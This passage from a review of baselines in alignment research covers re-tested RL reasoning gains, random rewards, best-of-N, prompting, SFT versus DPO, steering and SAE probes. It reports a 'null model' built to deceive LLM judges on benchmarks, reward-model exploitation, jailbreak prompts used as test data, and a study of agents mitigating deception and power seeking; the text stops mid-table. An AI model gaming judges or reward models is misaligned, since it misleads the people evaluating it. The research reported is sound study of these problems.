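or 8.3 points. Taking out the sampling noise leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, from the choice of questions. More runs cannot reduce that part. Two models that answer the same questions share some of this error, but a lead on one year's competition may still disappear on the next. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, gained 10 points over the untrained model on AIME'24 and lost about one on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues see such drops as signs of overfitting.

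The prompt and the limit on answer length affect some models more than others. Instruction-tuned models did worse when the team removed the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can do better without one. A test that puts every model's questions in the same template may therefore favour the trained model, which has learned to work with it. Published tests limited answers to about 3,000 tokens for some models and 32,768 for others. A low limit cuts off a long solution before the final answer, so the grading program marks it wrong.

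The team then retested published models under consistent conditions, with the best sampling settings for each. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over R1-Distill on several benchmarks. In the new tests, the models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, compared with R1-Distill's 28.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. DeepScaleR, which also started from R1-Distill, scored 37.0% and improved on the other benchmarks too.

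Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already trained on reasoning examples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% before reinforcement learning, and three versions trained with it scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Those gains are too large to be noise on a test of that size. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so the gains were not evidence of a better training method.

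### Untrained models with scores that were too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at the scores that seven popular papers on reinforcement learning reported for models before training, and compared them with Qwen's official figures and those from *A Sober Look*. They found that most of the papers had substantially under-reported these scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Some of the papers claimed that models could learn to reason from a single example, from their own confidence or even from random rewards.

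*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had reported about 64% for the same model, similar to the result in *A Sober Look*. The table shows how much the claims in *Spurious Rewards* depend on which starting score is used.

| Training signal in *Spurious Rewards* | Reported gain | Implied final score | Lead over 64.3% |
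|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78% | 14 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 points | 76% | 11 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 74% | 9 points |
| One training example | 24.4 points | 73% | 9 points |
| Random rewards | 21.4 points | 70% | 6 points |
| Answer format only | 16.4 points | 65% | 1 point |

Measured against the higher starting score, rewarding only the answer format achieves almost nothing, and random rewards lose most of their apparent effect. But the last column may understate the gains, because the final scores come from the original test and better settings might have raised them too. If better settings added 15 points to every model, the reported gains would be correct. To settle this, someone has to test the untrained and trained models under the same good conditions, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to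 release their trained models and individual answers.

They also acknowledge that some of Qwen's official scores used worked examples in the prompt, while some of the papers tested their trained models without any. They think training that improves reasoning should at least beat an untrained model given worked examples, because these are easy to add to a prompt. If correcting the test settings improves the untrained model just as much, the training may mostly have taught the model to present its answers in the expected form.

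Papers continued to report low starting scores. Zhong and colleagues listed untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 43.6% on MATH-500, about 21 points below its score in *A Sober Look*. The low score doesn't affect their main comparison, which is between trained models. A low starting score matters more for Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who investigated in *Mirage or Method?* when the surprising results hold. Their untrained model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, started at 40.8%, compared with 64.6% in *A Sober Look*.

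### When can random rewards help?

A random reward contains no information about an answer, so on average it should not change a model. The basic policy gradient multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π. If the reward R does not depend on the response y, the average over responses is

$$\mathrm{mean}[R]\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\mathrm{mean}[R]\;\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

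Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. RLOO, which follows the true gradient, and REBEL, which is based on regression, left the model's accuracy unchanged. With GRPO, accuracy rose in a run with one seed and fell in a run with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also tended to favour whichever one the model was more likely to choose at the start. Oertell and colleagues attribute these effects to features such as clipping and normalisation, which make GRPO depart from the true gradient.

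If GRPO strengthens a model's existing habits, random rewards should help where those habits are already good. Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea, which they call model-task alignment. They measured it with pass@k, which is pass@32 with k answers instead of 32. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

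They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and on logic puzzles with several kinds of reward, using DAPO, a GRPO variant. By their measure, Qwen was strong at maths, and both models were strong at Operation, a set of problems that define unfamiliar mathematical symbols. Both were weak at SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation |
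|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 70.0% |
| Answer format only | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 31.5% | 68.8% |

Random and incorrect rewards mostly helped where the model was already strong. Memorising test questions during pretraining can't explain all of Qwen's gains. Given the first 80% of a question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 40% of the time on MATH-500 but never on Operation, where random rewards still raised its score by 26 points.

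The low starting score makes the MATH-500 results less convincing. After training with random rewards, Qwen scored 57.5%, seven points below the untrained model in *A Sober Look*. Training on one carefully chosen example brought it to 65.2%, about the same as that untrained score. In both cases, Qwen could have learned the test's format rather than become better at mathematics. The same doubt applies to some extent to Operation, although rewarding the format alone raised Qwen's score there by only 10 points.

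The rule also has exceptions. Llama counts as weak at maths, but rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer raised its MATH-500 score by 5.2 points, nearly as much as the 6.1 points it gained from rewards for correct answers. On Counterfactual, a set of questions with invented facts on which both models were supposedly strong, random rewards raised Llama's score by only 0.8 points, well within the noise.

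Correct rewards were far more reliable, improving both models on every task. The clearest case is Qwen on SynLogic, which rose from 1.5% to 42.6%. That score stayed at 1.5% when training rewarded the answer format, and also when it used only the model's wrong answers, although on MATH-500 the second method had worked almost as well as full training. A badly formatted baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the 41-point gain.

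## Which simple alternatives can match a trained model?

Even a properly tested untrained model is a weak baseline if researchers use only its first answer to a bare prompt. They can get better results from the same weights by sampling several responses and keeping the best, or by adding examples to the prompt. Plain SFT on the preferred responses does require training, but it is simpler than DPO or PPO. Each alternative omits one part of preference training, so comparing against it helps identify what that part adds.

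### Choosing among existing outputs

Best-of-N draws N samples from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Comparing a trained model with this baseline tests whether training does more than select responses the reference model could already produce. The baseline's only settings are N and sampling options such as temperature, so it is hard to undertune.

Always returning the best response changes the distribution of responses, and KL divergence measures by how much. Rank all the reference model's possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let u be the chance that a random response scores lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, u has density Nuᴺ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the reference model is

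$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the N samples almost never include duplicates. If a model has two possible responses, each with probability one half, best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, and the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats. In this case, plotting reward against the formula's KL value would make best-of-N look less efficient than it is.

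Beirami and colleagues also showed that, with the reward model as judge, best-of-N beats a single response from the reference model at most N/(N+1) of the time. This is because the single response has a 1/(N+1) chance of scoring highest among all N+1 responses.

If rewards follow a normal distribution, an ideal policy would earn only slightly more than best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward for one prompt. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective weights each response by exp(r/β), which moves the bell curve up by s²/β without changing its width. If this shift is measured in units of s, the KL divergence is half its square, so the largest gain for a given KL is s√(2KL). Best-of-N gains e_N × s on average, where e_N is the expected maximum from the calculation for tuning trials.

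| N | KL (nats) | Best-of-N's average gain, in units of s | Largest possible gain at that KL | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 99% |

In every row, best-of-N gets between 91% and 93% of the largest possible gain.

Best-of-N can reduce the model's variety even when the KL divergence is low. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for other measures of distance, including the KL divergence with the distributions swapped. The bound on this swapped divergence is 12.2 nats for N = 16, because best-of-16 returns a response from the bottom half of the ranking only about once in 65,000 prompts.

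### How close trained models come to the limit

Real rewards need not follow a normal distribution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, published in May 2026, researchers at Apple derived the largest possible gain for any distribution. If π* is the optimal policy for a given β, its average reward exceeds the reference model's by

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

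The proof uses the same formula as DPO, which expresses the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Averaging this over the optimal policy's responses gives β KL(π*‖π_ref) plus the prompt term, and averaging it over the reference model's responses gives −β KL(π_ref‖π*) plus the same term. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the prompt term and leaves β times the sum of the two divergences.

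The optimal policy isn't available to sample from, but the researchers showed how to estimate the reward limit by sampling from the reference model and weighting each response by exp(r/β). About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for most values of β, so a group can estimate how much training could increase the reward before training a model.

The experiments covered two tasks. For safety, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model responded to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The TL;DR summarisation task used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The experiments included 13 configurations each of PPO and GRPO for safety, 15 each for summarisation, and values of N from 1 to 10,000. The table shows each method's largest reward gain within the range of KL values studied.

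| Method | Safety, gain | Safety, share of limit | Summarisation, gain | Summarisation, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

Best-of-N needed very large values of N to reach those maximum gains. But it stayed close to the limit at lower KL values too, while the PPO and GRPO runs in the main figure were well below the limit throughout.

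For PPO on summarisation, the researchers left the two runs with the highest gains (0.214 and 0.212) out of that figure because their learning curves were too noisy. They showed a run that reached 0.187 instead, which lowered PPO from 55% of the limit to 48%. PPO is far from the limit either way, so the choice does not affect the main finding.

The paper attributes the shortfall to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The sweeps are too narrow to establish that, particularly for PPO. On summarisation, 12 of the 15 PPO runs used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. The only run with a lower rate gained 0.212, compared with 0.163 for a run with a higher rate and otherwise identical listed settings. No PPO run used a β above 0.02, although Huang and colleagues had used 0.05 in the setup that the study reproduced, and GRPO did best at 0.07.

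GRPO's shortfall on safety is harder to attribute to tuning, because all 13 runs gained between 1.89 and 2.12. Two runs with the same listed settings gained 2.10 and 1.91, so the seed or some unlisted setting made almost as much difference as the whole sweep.

All these gains were measured with the reward model that each method was optimising. For summarisation, that was a 1-billion-parameter model. A similar model in the TL;DR reproduction agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs. A method that comes closer to the limit also exploits more of the reward model's errors, so the best-of-N summaries may not have been better to read.

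Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO on dialogue. If the Apple result carries over to that task, best-of-128 was a stronger baseline than a real PPO run would have been, at least by the reward model's score.

### When training becomes cheaper

The usual objection to best-of-N is that every query costs N responses. Let T be the compute for training, including the hyperparameter search, g the compute to generate one response and v the compute to score it. A trained model needs g per query, and best-of-N needs N(g + v), so training becomes cheaper after

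$$Q=\frac{T}{(N-1)\,g+N\,v}$$

queries. Suppose a response takes one GPU-second to generate and a tenth of a second to score. With N = 16, a single training run of 40 GPU-hours pays for itself after about 8,700 queries, and a search of 15 such runs after about 130,000. PPO and GRPO need a reward model too, so its cost cancels out. DPO does not need one, so in a comparison with DPO the cost of the reward model should come off T.

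A popular product would quickly exceed either figure, so best-of-N can seldom replace training in such a product. As a baseline in a research paper, however, it takes little compute. Under the same assumptions, running best-of-16 on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would take about four GPU-hours, a tenth of one training run. Researchers can also train a model to imitate the selected responses, as in the best-of-N cloning that Spangher and colleagues included in their ranking.

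Best-of-N can only select from responses the model already produces. If each response succeeds with probability p and a program can recognise success, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the original model produced the quotation 0.48% of the time, so best-of-16 would have succeeded on about 7% of attempts, compared with 10% after reinforcement learning. When the starting rate was 14%, best-of-16 would have succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 98.7% after reinforcement learning. In both cases, training mostly made one response about as reliable as the best of 16. On maths problems, selecting responses this way is only a diagnostic, because the checking program needs the correct answer, which a real user doesn't have.

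### Prompting with a few examples

If a few examples in the prompt produce the desired behaviour, the model was already capable of it, and training mainly makes it the default. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for evidence of this by comparing chat models with their base models. For each token in an answer by Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, they checked how highly the base model ranked it in the same position. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" or "However", or parts of a refusal.

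These percentages somewhat understate the effect of training, because a few different tokens at the start can determine the rest of an answer. The test gave the base model the chat model's answer up to each point, so it measured how often the two models agreed once a good answer was under way.

URIAL is an alternative to training that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, made up of general instructions and three fixed question-and-answer examples. The researchers wrote the example answers in the style of a chat assistant, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the models' responses to 1,000 test instructions on a scale of 1 to 5.

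The Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B also scored higher with URIAL than after RLHF (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower (4.33 against 4.47).

The style of the examples mattered. With ordinary examples instead of URIAL's rewritten ones, Llama 2 7B scored 3.18, little better than its 2.90 with no examples. A researcher who had tried only ordinary examples would have concluded that prompting cannot compete with RLHF, so a prompting baseline needs tuning too. Lin and colleagues suggested that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

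Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores from 1 to 10. These are the results for five of them:

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
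| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The fine-tuned version had the higher average score over both turns in all nine cases. URIAL won the first turn only on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the same two models as in the original paper. The original result therefore held for those models but not for newer ones, perhaps because developers had become better at fine-tuning.

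The second-turn responses were weak partly because every example in the prompt had only one turn. Using two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

Sampling settings explained part of URIAL's apparent success. Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 and a repetition penalty. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at high temperatures, while the fine-tuned version did about equally well at every setting. A comparison at temperature 1 would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of training, much as happened when untrained reasoning models were tested with poor settings.

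More examples narrowed the gap, although the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also searched for the examples that gave the highest MT-Bench score. With three of these added to URIAL's, Llama 3.1 8B reached 7.81 on the first turn, compared with 8.27 for the fine-tuned version. But they used MT-Bench both to select the examples and to report the result, so 7.81 is probably somewhat too high.

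When the same high-quality examples were used either in the prompt or as SFT data, the two approaches were almost equal on the first turn, but SFT was clearly better on the second. Prompting is therefore a serious alternative to training for a group with only a few dozen good examples and single-turn tasks.

### SFT on the preferred responses

DPO learns from both responses in a pair. Training on the preferred response alone tests whether the rejected one adds anything.

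Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran this comparison with the same pairs for both methods. They took UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. The remaining preferred responses were better than the rejected ones, but came from weaker models than the two Llama models the team trained. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

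| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred responses taught the models to imitate weaker ones. DPO used the same preferred responses and improved the models slightly, so the contrast with the rejected responses must have helped. A lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from SFT, but imitating weaker models was still very unlikely to improve the models.

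In a second experiment, the preferred responses came from the 8-billion-parameter model itself and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. The average was 63.9 before training. SFT lowered it to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. DPO with the preferred and rejected responses swapped gave 63.2, so DPO training by itself did not cause the gain. However, the gain was only 0.4 points and might disappear if training were repeated with a few other seeds.

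A toy experiment produced a much larger effect. The 3-billion-parameter model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO left the number almost unchanged at 6.1.

A theoretical result helps to explain how DPO can go so far beyond its data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, showed that if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

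$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

Setting β = 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power. A response twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times as likely, relative to one equally common in both. Training usually stops long before this point, but the formula shows which way training pushes the model.

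The same paper describes a case in which DPO reduces to SFT. Suppose the preferred responses are fixed and of high quality, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model. At the first update every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the average of ∇log π over the model's own samples is zero, as in the calculation for random rewards. The rejected responses cancel out, and what remains is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

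which is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2. Later in training the weights differ between pairs, so the equivalence is only approximate.

The two papers disagree about which property of the data matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that improving the preferred responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred responses were roughly as good as the model's own, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses mattered more. Their 8-billion-parameter Tülu model matched the published Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks after training on pairs from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from far larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

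SFT on the preferred responses is a weak baseline when those responses are no better than what the model already writes. When they come from a stronger model or have passed a correctness check, SFT can outperform DPO, as it did in Li's maths experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A DPO paper that uses such data needs the SFT result to show that its pairs were worth collecting.

### Length and constant responses

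All these comparisons depend on the judge, and a preference for long answers can distort them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the reward gained in RLHF. A trained model can therefore beat its baseline just by writing longer answers.

The simplest way to check whether length explains a model's score is to report the average answer length beside it. Length is an unlikely explanation for URIAL's results. With three examples in its prompt, Mistral 7B outscored its fine-tuned version but also wrote longer answers, averaging 186 words compared with 155. With eight examples, it averaged 161 words and scored almost the same as with three. On Llama 2 70B, URIAL won with answers a third shorter than the RLHF model's.

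AlpacaEval 2 calculates its length-controlled win rate by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from several inputs, including the difference in length between the two answers, then recalculating the win rate with that difference set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the length term contributes 0.5. Removing that term leaves −0.09, or a win rate of about 48%. The correction may go too far if the longer answers were better because they contained more useful information, and it doesn't correct for other aspects of style.

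*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same response to every instruction, can outscore trained models on automatic benchmarks. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. By comparison, the best SimPO model in the original SimPO paper reached 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 averaged 8.99 on MT-Bench in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

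The researchers designed that response to deceive the judge, and an ordinary fixed sentence would score far lower, so the result is poor evidence that honest rankings on these benchmarks are wrong. But a high score alone cannot establish that a model answers questions, even after length control. Researchers can also exploit a judge's weaknesses without intending to, particularly when they use the same judge to choose between many configurations.

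Evaluation has improved in some respects since then. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported win rates with and without length control and added maths problems with checkable answers, and Li used only such problems. A program that compares final answers doesn't reward responses for being long or polite. Open-ended requests have no final answer to check, and both Gorbatovski's and Khorasani's teams still used a model to judge responses to them.

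## Do alignment methods other than preference training have the same problem?

Some methods for controlling and monitoring language models without preference training looked promising until someone compared them with a good prompt or a simple classifier. In automated alignment research, where AI agents search for training methods, the problem is that the agents made far more attempts than the people they were compared with.

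### Steering and AxBench

Steering changes a model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) while the model writes a response. For example, a researcher can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge by adding a bridge-related vector to one layer's activations.

Such vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one afterwards.

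Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler vectors. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, tested two layers in each, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE features. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, then adds the result to each activation h:

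$$w=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-},\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha w$$

The steering strength α is a hyperparameter. Raising it made every method's responses less relevant to the user's instruction. The team therefore had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

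Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, as when a model mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request.

Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. For every concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning had no steering strength to choose, so only the steering methods could benefit from this part of the search.

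They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | – |
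| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

On average, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs at steering. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE average stayed near 0.17. Anyone proposing SAEs as a practical way to control a model would need to explain that gap. Earlier benchmarks had compared only a few methods on small tasks.

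The detection results are more mixed. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, easily beat SAEs whose features the team chose by description. When the team instead used the labelled examples to choose each feature, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the deficit therefore came from choosing the wrong feature, much as a poor learning rate can make a sound algorithm look weak. Better selection did not help with steering.

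### Do better labels rescue sparse autoencoders?

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the poor SAE results on the automatic descriptions, which often focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling the features differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They discarded tags with too few posts, removed features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

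With these labels, SAEs steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model much better than in AxBench. On several forums they came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting. To check their setup, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the original descriptions and got results similar to AxBench's.

The match with LoRA is less impressive than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to work with than many of the automatic descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags.

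Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned steering strength more carefully than AxBench did. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and used cross-validation over 20 instructions, so each choice was based on about three times as many instructions as in AxBench. They describe AxBench as using a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept, so theirs was not the first search for each feature. To guard against overfitting, Jørgensen and Hansen set the labelling thresholds by hand using one layer and seven forums, then also tested the method on a second layer and four more forums.

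The team's most useful result may be about the labels. When steering was rated only on the concept, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. The features that the pipeline selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, even without the step that checked for an effect on the output. In AxBench, choosing features by how well they classified texts had not improved steering. The two studies used different data and selection rules, so it is still unclear how well detection predicts steering.

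Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting outperforms steering, but someone who only wants the model to mention baseball still has no reason to ignore prompting. They acknowledge this, describing steering as controlled damage to the model that makes it less useful in production.

### Probing for harmful requests

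A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a user has harmful intent, from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe takes a few SAE features as input instead of the full activations.

In an online discussion with the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, another participant pointed out that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe trained on its features has less information to use than one trained on the activations. Each feature is also nearly a linear function of the activations, so a linear probe can already learn most of what an SAE probe can. Researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would rely less on accidental patterns in the training data and work better on new kinds of input.

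In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with linear probes on prompts with harmful intent. They describe the test data as containing new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this result, they made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

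*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison under conditions that make probing difficult. On average across datasets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression under every condition. They did better on some datasets, but in a large collection some wins are likely by chance. The team therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods helped, and could not build a combination that consistently beat a combination of the baselines alone.

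Kantamneni and colleagues also tried uses where SAEs had seemed to offer benefits beyond accuracy, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results there too. The team had published more favourable findings a few months earlier, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new ones "substantially more negative". It warns that newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without necessarily doing better on practical tasks.

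In the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a reader argued that using the same layer for every task was unfair. A model might represent a concept with a few clear features at one layer and spread it across many at another. A linear probe can combine many features, but an SAE probe limited to a few cannot. Choosing the layer separately for each task, for both kinds of probe, would test this objection.

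### When the score is not the purpose

In RLHF, there is usually little reason to use a method if another gives better results with less compute. An interpretability method that does worse in such a comparison may still be useful, because researchers may want to know which concepts a model uses as well as classify its inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues limited their conclusion accordingly and did not rule out other uses for SAEs.

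Marks argued that probing doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down into clear, complete concepts, and that even a perfect SAE might not improve a probe's results on new data. He saw losing to a linear probe mainly as evidence that the task did not need interpretability. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. The researcher also thought most of the promising uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

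Marks gave an example from his own work of a baseline that weakened the evidence for a method. His team had used SHIFT, in which a person inspects SAE features and removes unwanted ones, to stop a classifier of people's occupations from relying on gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But SHIFT needs no labelled data that isolates gender, and he still expected this to matter for concepts that are harder to isolate than gendered words.

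Methods for discovering problems in a model also need baselines, but of a different kind. In an auditing exercise that Marks mentioned, investigators looked for a problem in a model and found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to examining the model's internals. Comparing classification accuracy would not have revealed this.

Whether a simple baseline can replace unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, also depends on the purpose. The DeepMind researcher listed unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs had disappointed, but that is evidence about SAEs, not about unlearning methods in general. Two simple baselines would be to instruct the model not to discuss the topic and to filter its answers. Either might match an unlearning method on a question-and-answer test while leaving the knowledge in the weights. That could be enough for a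 company that controls access to its model, but not for one that releases the weights, because users could remove the instruction or the filter.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better training methods. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt, saw the scores and tried again. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks.

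For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training with three seeds.

| Failure | Human ideas | Agents' methods | Best human score | Agents' best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 163 | at least 51% | 82% |
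| Jailbreaks | 7 | 152 | 10% | 67% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 162 | 23%, but failed the capability check | 41% |
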